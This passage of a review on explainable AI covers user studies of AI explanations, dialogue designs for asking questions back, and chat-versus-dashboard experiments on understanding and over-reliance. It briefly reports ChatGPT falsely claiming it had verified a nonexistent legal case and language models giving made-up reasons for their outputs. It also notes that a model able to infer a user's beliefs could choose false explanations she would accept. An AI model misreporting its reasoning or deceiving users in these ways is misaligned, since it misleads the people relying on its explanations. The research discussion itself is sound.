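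The researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of using an AI, so they knew the true explanation and could make the highlight wrong by an exact amount. They slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered. Afterwards they asked participants to describe the rule.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who described the right rule |
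|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Understanding clearly suffered once the highlight was 30% off. It is unclear whether a 15% error matters, because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues interpret the lack of any further drop from 70% to 55% as a sign of a threshold, but the reason may just be that people who are already close to guessing can't get much worse.

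The average scores don't show how widely participants differed. With a perfect highlight, fewer than half (23 of 51) predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many of the others did no better than chance. With the two worst highlights, nobody got more than 15. So errors in the explanation mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the curves well. The format itself seems to have confused some participants. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked for the rule, and didn't mention the curve underneath.

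Many participants thought they had understood when they hadn't. In the group with perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two worst groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although their groups' predictions were barely better than chance. Researchers call this the illusion of understanding, and it also occurs in other tasks and among experts. Baer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people thought they understood more than they could demonstrate. Suh and colleagues cite work showing that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped to design.

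Baer and colleagues provide some evidence about when self-reports are informative. People's ratings correlated with their actual accuracy only when the highlight was fully correct (coefficients of 0.28 to 0.43), and even then only among those who predicted well. Among the rest, the correlation was roughly zero. This is only a hint, because the two subgroups had 23 and 28 people, and sorting people by the outcome before looking for a correlation is unreliable. If it holds up, satisfaction surveys are least informative about the users a developer would most want to find, those who haven't understood.

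### Good predictions from a wrong idea

Prediction tests can mislead as well. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 curves correctly, only 12 described the right rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to react to the shape under the highlight without forming any idea of the rule, or they may have had the right idea but been unable to put it into words, and one free-text question can't distinguish these possibilities.

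Something similar could happen with the loan. Suppose that younger applicants have missed more payments. Someone who believes the lender refuses people for being young would then predict many decisions correctly, but for the wrong reason. A question about the effect of a change would reveal the mistake. If asked whether the applicant would have got the loan by being 20 years older with the same finances, this person would say yes, even though the formula doesn't use age. It therefore seems sensible to include some questions of this kind in any prediction test, particularly ones that separate inputs that usually go together. Baer and colleagues also warn that people who can predict an AI well don't necessarily work well with it.

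Knowing a rule and being able to use it may call for different explanations. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained student assistants explained the board game *Quarto!* to 104 people who had never played it. Some explanations concentrated on the pieces, the board and the rules, others on strategy and the point of the game, and the rest connected the two. Participants who heard the connected version scored higher on knowing how to play, but no higher on knowing facts about the game, so a quiz on the facts alone would have missed the difference. The effect was small (about 4.5% of the variance), and a person explaining a game is very different from an AI explaining a decision.

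### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

A more ambitious test is whether people can learn from an AI something that nobody knew before. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They searched its network for concepts, each a direction in its activations associated with a certain kind of plan. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Then they collected chess positions that showed each concept clearly and turned them into puzzles.

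Four of the world's best players took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines of its calculation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
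| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

The last column follows from the percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw. All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

In one puzzle, a player developed a bishop to the natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and tempted the opponent to chase it off with a pawn, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for AlphaZero in one line. After seeing the calculation, the player called the idea clever and explained why it worked. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on that concept and two out of four in the last round. Learning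 failed with another concept, which involved valuing space over material, where a player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The study describes no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could be due to warming up or to easier puzzles in the last round, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have become better at predicting AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as becoming better at chess, though with a program this strong the two are surely close. On the other hand, the scoring may have missed some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

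The players were also about as well prepared as pupils can be. AlphaZero gave them moves, and they worked out the reasons from their long experience of chess. Schut and colleagues say they relied on this ability to avoid needing a shared language. The participants who looked at highlighted curves had no such knowledge, which may be a large part of why so many of them learned nothing.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

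If people can learn from explanations, they can presumably also learn the wrong thing. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this by asking 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. After a pretest, participants classified 12 photographs in four groups of 40. One group had no AI, one received only the AI's answer, and the other two also received an explanation written by GPT-4o. The AI's answer was always right, but in one group the explanation cited features of a different style, and the researchers made sure that nobody could catch the error just by checking it against the photograph. Everyone then classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

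| Help during practice | Correct classifications afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues report a "misinformation effect", a term from research on how false information distorts memory of an event. They conclude that wrong explanations damaged procedural knowledge, meaning the ability to do the task alone, but their results don't really support this. The difference between the groups with correct and wrong explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and people who had received wrong explanations still improved by 11.2 points on their pretest, compared with 13.7 for correct explanations and 13.8 for the answer alone. The conclusion depends on a further analysis of how far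 scores fell once the AI's help ended. Compared with the group without AI, scores fell by an extra 13.1 points after wrong explanations and an extra 12.9 after the answer alone. With only six test buildings per person, the study could have missed a real effect, so wrong explanations may still harm people's ability.

There is somewhat better evidence that wrong explanations harmed people's understanding of the reasons. A language model graded people's descriptions of the styles, in good agreement with two human graders. People who had received wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had received only the AI's answer (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly lower than the other two groups. This fits the idea that someone can learn a skill from right answers while absorbing false reasons for them, which a test of classifying buildings alone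 would not have shown. For a designer, the answer-only group is the most useful comparison, since leaving the explanation out is always an option. People who received correct explanations described the styles no better than people who received none.

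## Building a dialogue in which the person can ask back

The people who had to predict an AI's labels from highlighted curves could not ask what the highlight meant, although some of them seem to have needed to. Users of real systems often cannot ask either. In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that helps decide what support a jobseeker gets. According to *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg (Berman, 2026), the tool lists ten factors behind each assessment, such as the person's city, without explaining how they contributed. One caseworker complained of not always understanding "what tilts the scale". Letting the caseworker ask could address this, but the system would have to work out what kind of question it had been asked, and every design for answering assumes something about what the person already knows.

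### Five kinds of question

A system that takes questions about a decision has to recognise at least five kinds.

| Question | What it asks for | Answer for the refused loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The inputs behind the output | Her debts and missed payment outweighed her income |
| Why not? | The difference from an alternative she has in mind | Her brother got the loan because he has no missed payment |
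| What if? | The output for a changed input | With 10,000 less debt, the lender would approve her |
| How could I change it? | A change that gives the output she wants | 12,000 more income, or 7,500 less debt |
| How sure are you? | The chance that the output is wrong | The formula doesn't say |

The system can answer "What if" with a single run of the model, but "How could I change it" requires a search that usually finds several answers, so the system has to choose among them. It could truthfully tell the applicant that a clean record would have been enough, but she can't change her record now. "How sure are you" is the hardest of the five questions for this lender. Her score of −0.6 measures how far she is from the cut-off, not the probability that she would fail to repay. To estimate that probability, the lender would need records of how many people with similar scores repaid.

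### Who may say what next

A dialogue protocol lists the moves each side can make and when. Much of the groundwork comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who classifies dialogues by their starting situation and purpose. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion and is meant to resolve it. An explanation dialogue starts because one person knows something the other doesn't, and is meant to pass it on. Walton adds an examination dialogue, which tests whether the explanation worked. For example, the lender could ask the applicant what would happen if she earned 10,000 more.

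Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objected that models like Walton's were idealised and not derived from real conversations. They labelled by hand the moves in 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question sessions and supreme court transcripts. In the protocol they drew from these, a question opens the dialogue, and the explainer either explains or asks a clarifying question. The listener can then acknowledge the explanation, ask for more or challenge it. A challenge starts an argument in which either side can counter or concede before the explanation resumes. Madumal and colleagues then tested the protocol on 101 dialogues between 14 people and a simulated agent, and report that the protocol matched them closely.

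People do talk like this, but the protocol guarantees little to the person asking. A dialogue can end straight after an explanation, without any sign that the listener has understood, and an argument can end on a counter-argument that nobody has answered. Madumal and colleagues also left out commitments, the rules that record what each side has accepted, because they could not observe any in their data. If the lender's system concedes that a payment missed in hospital is weak evidence, the protocol still allows it to cite the same payment against her two turns later.

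### From a sentence to a query and back

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that supplies the answers a protocol does not, for any model that classifies cases from a table of data. Suppose the applicant types "What if I owed 10,000 less?" A language model translates her question into a query, in a small formal language, that selects her case, lowers her debts by 10,000 and requests a prediction. TalkToModel runs the query on the actual loan model, which returns an approval, and inserts the result into a ready-made sentence for that kind of query. If she then types "And if I earned 10,000 more instead?", another operation searches the earlier conversation to find whom she is asking about.

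The formal language also has operations for ranking inputs by importance, finding counterfactuals and describing the cases the model tends to get wrong. Slack and colleagues checked it against 31 questions that Liao and colleagues had collected from interviews with designers of AI products, and found it could express 30 of them. They had left out social questions, such as what results other people got. A refused applicant might care about those more than about most of the 31.

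When someone asks which inputs mattered, TalkToModel has to choose between attribution methods that may disagree. It runs LIME with four settings and a version of SHAP, then tests each on the model. The test adds random noise *ε* to the inputs that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\mathrm{Fudge}(f, \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{m}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl| f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} + \epsilon_n \odot \mathbf{m}) \bigr|$$

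Here *f* is the model, **x** is the case and **m** marks which inputs to disturb. For each explanation method, TalkToModel disturbs the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on up to half of the inputs, and adds up the results. It answers with the method that has the highest total, unless the user has asked for a particular one.

This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but the total depends only on which inputs a method ranks highest, not on whether it marks them as helping or hurting. An attribution that wrongly showed the applicant's debts raising her score would do as well as the correct one if the order were the same. With only three inputs, the test would use only the top one.

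A larger risk is that the system misreads the question. When crowd workers reworded a set of test questions, the best translator produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of those about credit data, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 76.8% of those about diabetes. For queries whose structure had not appeared in its training examples, the figure was between 24% and 51%. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, and in a study with users TalkToModel failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. But the translator can only write valid queries, because the system sets the probability of anything else to zero. A misread question can therefore still produce a query that runs and gives the user a correct answer to a different question. The ready-made sentences restate the conditions ("on data with age greater than 30"), which helps an attentive user notice the mistake.

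### When a language model answers freely

Slack and colleagues used ready-made sentences so that the system could not add anything its calculations had not produced. A language model that writes the answer itself offers no such guarantee. It can handle almost any question in almost any wording, but its reply may have no connection to how the decision was made.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, illustrate this with an invented case. David tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. It recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it replies that it put family-friendly parks first because of what he had told it. This may be true, or the assistant may have searched the conversation afterwards for a reason that fitted. David can't tell which, and the more closely the reply matches what he said earlier, the less reason he sees to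 question it.

Asking again doesn't necessarily help either. Berman recounts how lawyers suing an airline in 2023 asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real. It replied that it had double-checked and found the case in legal databases, but the case did not exist. Berman's explanation is that language models write one token at a time without keeping an internal state, so they have no record of how they arrived at a claim. Lindsey's experiments suggest that this explanation goes too far, but even in those experiments the model gave a made-up reason, which is the problem for someone asking back.

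Berman cites an intermediate design by Bordt and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a written description of a simple, interpretable model and had them answer questions about it. The answers mostly stuck to the description, though the sample was very small. In the loan example, this would mean giving the chatbot the formula. It could still get the sum wrong, but anyone with the formula could catch the error.

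### Six turns on the loan

Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved her brother. A good reply tells her that he has the same income and debts but no missed payment. Next she asks why being 26 counts against her. The reply should say that it doesn't, because the formula ignores age. Finally, she says she'll reapply once she earns 10,000 more. Although she hasn't asked a question, the reply should warn her that this would still leave her 2,000 short.

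| Her message | Query and ready-made sentence | Language model answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Why me and not my brother? | No operation picks out the difference between two people, so she may get a ranking of her own inputs | May name a difference that the formula doesn't use |
| Why does my age count against me? | Queries can only mention inputs in the data, so the system may answer about another input | May accept that age counts and invent a reason |
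| I'll reapply when I earn 10,000 more. | May treat this as a "what if" and correctly predict a refusal, without saying what would be enough | May wish her luck |

The protocol from the 398 dialogues allows all six turns, but it wouldn't catch the last mistake because her plan to reapply could easily be mistaken for an acknowledgement, after which the dialogue can close.

The question about age contains a false assumption, and existing systems handle false assumptions badly. Berman cites a review of ten conversational systems, none of which could deal with one. In a comparison of three systems, only the one he had helped to build could. This is encouraging for his design, but he was also one of the two people who made the comparison. The message about the raise shows that both designs in the table also lack a record of what the applicant believes, so they have no basis for offering a correction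 unprompted.

### Correcting the listener's model

Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues developed for planning robots, is built around such a record. The system has its own model *M<sub>S</sub>* and an estimate *M<sub>L</sub>* of the listener's. An explanation is the smallest set of corrections *ε* to the listener's model that makes the system's decision *d* look right in it:

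$$\varepsilon^{*} = \underset{\varepsilon \,\subseteq\, \Delta(M_L, M_S)}{\arg\min}\ |\varepsilon| \quad \text{such that } d \text{ is right in } M_L + \varepsilon$$

where Δ is the set of points on which the two models differ.

Suppose the applicant doesn't know about the missed payment on her file and also thinks that debts have a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.8. She calculates her score as 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the refusal makes no sense to her. Correcting only the weight would lower her score to 0.4, which is still an approval, while correcting only the missed payment would lower it to −0.2, which is a refusal. The smallest explanation is therefore the missed payment, and the system doesn't need to mention the weight.

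This keeps the explanation short, and it resembles the way people pick one or two causes. But she still has the wrong weight. If she works out how much debt to pay off, she'll conclude that about 3,300 is enough, when she needs to pay off 7,500. She could pay 4,000, reapply and be refused again. The explanation meets the definition because it is enough to make one decision look right, but she needed it for a different purpose. A lender might also be happy with an explanation that ends as soon as she stops objecting.

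The method also assumes that people draw the right conclusions from whatever model they hold. If the applicant has read the published formula correctly but done the sum wrong, the two models are identical and the set of corrections is empty. The system could correct her only if it had recorded her false conclusion about the raise as a separate belief. In practice, estimating the listener's model is probably the hard part, and the definition takes that estimate as given.

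### What experts leave out

Human experts face the same problem whenever they explain a judgement. Berman studied 12 medical dialogues (130 utterances) from Norwegian consultations, a Swedish textbook and American operating theatres. He found that experts often explain by giving an argument that leaves at least one premise unsaid. A doctor who wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs told her that her blood oxygen was "a bit lower than one would expect", but didn't add that low oxygen can point to a lung problem. She had to supply this premise herself, and she asked whether this reading meant that her lungs were working poorly.

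Explanations of this kind are short because the listener fills in some of the reasoning, and "lower than one would expect" hints at which premise she needs to supply. Doctors spoke differently to each other. During an operation, one reported only a blood pressure of 177, and a colleague knew what to do with the number. How much to leave out should therefore depend on who is listening.

A machine that copies this habit can mislead without saying anything false. If the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment, she'll infer that missed payments always count against people. For the loan formula she is right, since the weight on missed payments is −1.0 whatever the other inputs are. Another model might count a missed payment against people only if they owe more than 15,000. The same sentence could then be true of her case but suggest a false general rule. Berman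 restricts his system to models in which each input pushes the prediction in a consistent direction, and takes the unsaid premises from the model's own weights. This limits the choice of model but makes the explanations' implications true as well. His system still assumes that both sides agree on what "high" or "low" is relative to, so the problem of the unstated baseline remains.

The doctors gave most of their explanations unprompted, and explicit requests were rare. This is stronger evidence than the small sample suggests, because Berman had found the Norwegian dialogues by searching for the word "why", which should have turned up more requests than usual. In a second study, he paired people up to chat about personality profiles that an AI had derived from their taste in music. One person in each pair could see how the AI had reached its results, and the other was told to find out what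 they were based on. They found out in only 9 of the 35 conversations. A system that explains its results only when asked the right question may therefore never explain them.

### Monitoring and scaffolding

Another approach treats explaining as a joint activity, in which the two sides work out what needs explaining as they go. It relies on monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching the listener for signs of what she has and hasn't understood. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond them, means giving the listener just enough help for the next step and withdrawing it once she can manage alone.

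At any moment *t*, the explainer has an estimate *M<sub>t</sub>* of what the listener understands and a goal *G<sub>t</sub>* for what she should understand, and acts on the gap between them. Both can change with each turn. After the first reply about the loan, the goal might be for the applicant to know that the missed payment decided the outcome. Once she mentions reapplying, the goal must also include knowing how much each input counts, and the estimate must drop because she is wrong about the raise. The system might show her the sum for a raise of 10,000 and leave her to find the raise that works. This approach makes weaker assumptions than model reconciliation, since the explainer can start with a poor estimate and improve it. But the framework, published in 2020, does not specify how to infer the estimate from someone's behaviour or how to measure the gap, both of which an engineer would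 need to know to build such a system.

A system that notices someone has failed to understand also needs to find out why. In another invented case from Mathur and Desai, a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation. Her arithmetic is fine, but she misreads which term to isolate first. The AI tutor detects each wrong answer but not its cause, whereas a human tutor would probably ask her what she was trying to do.

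Language models are fluent enough to ask this too and to follow up on the answer, but they seldom do. Shaikh and colleagues compared them with people at the same points in recorded conversations and found that the models were much less likely to ask for clarification or check that they had understood. They mostly wrote as if they and the other person already understood each other. Training on human preferences, a standard step in making chatbots, made such checks rarer still. This is likely because people who compare single replies prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better conversation. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but training on a preference for complete-looking answers would not correct the habit.

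In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed making this kind of conversation a goal of interpretability research, which otherwise mostly examines a model's internal workings. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model builds a picture of what the user understands and uses it to help her understand the model better. The approach would succeed only if the user learned something. They hope that people could learn concepts this way that no human has yet worked out, as the grandmasters may have done from AlphaZero, though AlphaZero could not talk with them.

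Kim and colleagues acknowledge the method's limitations. A conversation covers only what comes up in it, so the method gives up completeness for interaction. It also needs the model to cooperate, which makes it a poor choice for high-stakes safety work on models that might deceive. A model that can infer what a user believes could also predict which false explanation she would accept. Evaluation is difficult as well, because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people who ask different questions get different explanations, and if one of them learns more, it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the model.

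## Testing whether asking back helps

In a fair test of asking back, two groups get the same explanations, but only one can ask questions. Asking has helped if that group then predicts the model better or makes better decisions than the other. Few experiments come close to this design.

In the user study of TalkToModel, a system that turns typed questions into queries, most participants preferred the conversation to a dashboard of clickable charts and controls. Researchers disagree about whether the study also showed that conversation improves understanding. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, list it among the evidence that conversation leads to faster answers and better understanding. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, object that it relied on qualitative feedback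 and did not rigorously test understanding. The two groups may mean different things by "understanding". Someone who can find the right answer with the tool may still be unable to predict the model's behavior without it.

### A human expert behind the chat window

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested how much conversation can help under favourable conditions. They showed 120 university students and staff the labels that three image classifiers had given to the same five pictures, along with explanations of which parts of each picture each classifier had relied on. The labels were identical but the parts differed, so participants had to use the explanations alone to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. Half of them then chatted for about 15 minutes with what they believed was an AI system, though a human expert was typing the answers.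 The other half spent 15 minutes reading an explanation on their own. Then everyone took the same test again.

With LIME explanations, participants who chatted improved from 38% to 53% correct, and the readers improved from 37% to 40%. With Grad-CAM explanations, which colour the picture as a heatmap, those who chatted improved from 82% to 92%, while the readers fell from 81% to 79%. Trust in the explanations rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after a chat and hardly changed after reading.

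Judging from the transcripts, the chats may have helped because the expert could correct misunderstandings that someone writing an explanation in advance would probably not think of. Several participants, for example, took the heatmap literally and thought the classifier recognised animals by their body heat. One wondered how anyone could get heat from a picture. The expert could clear this up in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues admit that they often failed to anticipate what people would ask.

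This result doesn't carry over to an AI explainer. The expert knew how the explanation methods worked and could recognise the mistaken idea behind a question. We can't count on a language model to do either, or to avoid making up an answer. The researchers also picked pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so believing the explanations led people to the better classifier. They did not test whether a chat would make people trust a misleading explanation. Finally, the expert's answers covered things that the original material left out, while the readers received no new information. An average conversation was about 400 tokens long (27 turns of 14 tokens), which would fit on one page, so a page of answers to common questions might have helped as much.

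### Typed questions against written answers

Kruschel and colleagues came close to testing that possibility. In their pilot experiment, 42 people forecast bike rentals using a model the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each input, such as temperature or wind speed, affected the model's forecast. One group could also put questions to an assistant based on an OpenAI language model. The other group received prewritten answers, partly based on questions people had often asked in a pretest. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants lost access to this help, made new forecasts, and then answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

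The two groups did about equally well. Their forecasts were off by an average of 101 rentals with the assistant and 98 with the written answers, compared with 121 for the model. The assistant group got 50% of the questions about the model right and the written-answer group 47% (guessing would give 20%). On questions about the model's errors, they got 34% and 31% (guessing would give 17%). Because these differences are so small, Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result. That seems too confident, since with around 20 people per group, either kind of help could still have a moderate advantage. They also report that participants made only modest use of the help, so the study mainly tested the effect of making a conversation available, not the effect of having one.

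### Choosing questions from a list

A much more limited kind of asking did help in an experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, in which 200 lay people learned how a model predicts income. One group received all the explanations at once in a report. The other received the same explanations in a chat window by clicking on ready-made questions. Both groups had to guess each prediction before seeing it. Afterwards, without any help, the group that had chosen questions was better at predicting the model's output on ten cases (p < 0.004).

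Since the answers were fixed, the improvement can't be due to extra content or more fluent writing. It could be due to choosing what to ask, or just to getting the explanations in small portions. A third group that received the same portions in a fixed order would have helped separate these two possible causes.

### Conversation against a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with conversation and also measured reliance, meaning how far people followed the AI's advice. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, deciding each one alone before seeing the AI's verdict, and could then change their minds. The AI was wrong on three of the ten.

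One group saw the verdict without an explanation. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including attributions and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations by clicking on questions in a chat. A fourth had a similar chat that steered them towards the features they had relied on in their own first decision. The researchers added the fifth group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. This group could type anything to an assistant based on GPT-4.

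In He and colleagues' experiment, none of the conversational groups did significantly better than the dashboard group on understanding or trust, and the GPT-4 group scored significantly lower on the objective measure of understanding. These results don't support the abstract's claim that conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard, but Kruschel and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for both. The objective measure is also flawed, because it compares the three features that people named as most important for their own decision with the ones that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

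The results for reliance are more worrying. People agreed with the AI in 74% of their final decisions without explanations, 86% with the dashboard, and 89% with either the clickable chat or GPT-4. Much of the added agreement was over-reliance, or following the AI when it is wrong. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% with the dashboard, 23% with the clickable chat and 11% with GPT-4. Each person had at most three such cases, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between GPT-4 and the dashboard was significant. Most of the drop occurred with the dashboard, so the problem isn't specific to conversation, though talking freely to a language model seems to have made it worse. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, with no significant differences between groups, and every group did worse on average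 than the AI would have done alone.

He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to the illusion of understanding, which they call the illusion of explanatory depth, and suggest that fluent answers strengthen it. This is plausible, and people who felt they understood more also tended to over-rely more, but the experiment didn't manipulate the illusion. Tiredness might have contributed too, since the GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and agreeing with the AI is the easiest way to finish.

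### A drone study with the same numbers

A study of drone security appears to confirm this. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some background in AI to check 20 alerts from a system that detects attacks on drones. The system was wrong about six of them. Reported agreement with the AI was 0.74 without explanations, 0.86 with a dashboard and 0.89 with a chat assistant based on Llama 3.1. Accuracy was 0.62, 0.74 and 0.71 respectively, no higher with the chat assistant than with the dashboard.

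The agreement figures are the same as those in the loan experiment, and other results match too. On all four measures of reliance, the averages and standard deviations equal those He and colleagues report for the corresponding groups, to two decimal places. The test statistics are also the same, although one set should come from 57 people in three groups and the other from 306 people in five. For accuracy, the standard deviations and test statistic match, but the averages for the dashboard and the chat differ. Chance can't plausibly explain this overlap. Nguyen and colleagues don't cite the loan experiment, and the cause is unknown. Unless someone explains it, the drone study shouldn't count as independent evidence about reliance or accuracy.

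### Five users of a healthcare assistant

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), people with healthcare backgrounds used both a chat assistant and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. The researchers recruited ten participants but excluded five for suspected misuse of AI or other dishonest participation. The remaining five typically rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust.

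Asking helped in one task, where participants had to name the feature that contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With the chat, four of the five gave the answer for that patient. With the dashboard, which displayed the results for one patient next to those for the model as a whole, all five named the feature that mattered most overall. But the chat also confused one participant about which model was making the predictions. The participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model running the chat, when it was actually a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by how well the chat assistant writes. All three participants interviewed wanted the chat and the dashboard combined in one tool. With five people, the study can show that such problems occur but not how often.

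### Telling the model to check understanding

In the experiments with an AI so far, people mostly had to know what to ask. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether a language model could help with this. 277 people talked to Llama 3.1 70B for up to 15 minutes about the board game *Quarto*, the human sleep cycle or black holes. Some talked to a model instructed only to explain, and the others to one instructed to explain co-constructively, with monitoring and scaffolding.

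With either version, people's ratings of their own comprehension rose from about 2.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. But the researchers tested knowledge only after the conversation, and no group read a text instead, so we don't know how much people actually learned or how conversation compares with reading. The co-constructive instructions made no significant difference to the test scores. Both groups got 75% of the factual questions right, and the scores for applying the knowledge were 70% with the extra instructions and 67% without.

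With these instructions, the model asked more questions to check understanding, and people responded by explaining more themselves. Those who explained more scored slightly higher, though they may have known more to begin with. The model adapted less reliably to people's responses. In 14 conversations, someone signalled that they hadn't understood. The model's explanations then became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% more complex for *Quarto*, as measured by a standard index of text complexity.

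### The results side by side

In each row of the table, the first figure is for the condition named first. The drone study is not included.

| Comparison | Liking | Measured understanding | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: chat with a human expert or reading alone | Rated usefulness up 0.6 to 0.8 points; down 0.1 to 0.3 | Choice of best classifier up 10 to 15 points; between 2 down and 3 up | – | – |
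| Kruschel and colleagues: chat or written answers | – | 50%; 47% | – | Average error 101 rentals; 98 |
| Mindlin and colleagues: chosen questions or full report | – | Better with chosen questions | – | – |
| He and colleagues: clickable chat or dashboard | No significant difference | No significant difference | Agreement 89%; 86% | 67%; 65% |
| He and colleagues: GPT-4 chat or dashboard | No significant difference | Worse with GPT-4 | Agreement 89%; 86% | 63%; 65% |
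| Barbu and colleagues: chat or dashboard | Ease of use 2 points higher with chat | Main feature for one patient: 4 of 5; 0 of 5 | – | – |
| Fichtel and colleagues: co-constructive or plain instructions | – | Facts 75%; 75% | – | – |

Asking back helped most when compared with puzzling over an explanation alone or reading everything at once. It made little difference to average scores when compared with a good set of written answers or a dashboard. A sensible starting point for someone building such a system is therefore a short list of well-chosen questions with fixed answers, and open chat has not yet been shown to work better. The reliance column has few entries, which is unfortunate because they include the most serious warning.

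Most of the comparisons also don't separate the effect of conversation from the effects of reading more text and spending longer on it. The expert's answers gave people extra text, and the GPT-4 group spent nearly twice as long on the task as the dashboard group. Researchers could separate these effects by giving another group transcripts of other people's conversations. That group would read the same words but couldn't ask anything, so any remaining difference would be due to asking. Longer studies are also needed, because none of these experiments followed people beyond a single round of tasks. A loan officer who used such a system every day might learn to ask better questions or might stop asking.

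## Testing whether trust rises where it should

The people who chatted with a hidden expert in Zhang and colleagues' experiment trusted the explanations more afterwards. A rise in trust is good only if the system deserves it, since a lender with a bad formula would also like its loan officers to trust the formula more. But researchers often count a rise like this as a success. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), for example, compares three formats for explaining Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. All three raised people's total score on a trust questionnaire, and the paper concludes that systems with explanations "are more trusted overall".

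### Stated trust, reliance and warranted trust

Stated trust, which is the trust people report when asked, can differ from reliance. For example, a loan officer may say she doesn't trust the scoring tool but still approve every loan it recommends because checking takes time.

Neither shows whether the trust is warranted. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a person trusts an AI if she believes it can keep to some "contract" and accepts that she may be worse off if it doesn't. The contract could be to predict repayment accurately or to avoid discriminating. A study has to specify which, because a tool can keep one contract and break the other. Trust is warranted if it results from the AI's actual ability to keep the contract, so that making the AI better or worse at this would change how much the person trusts it.

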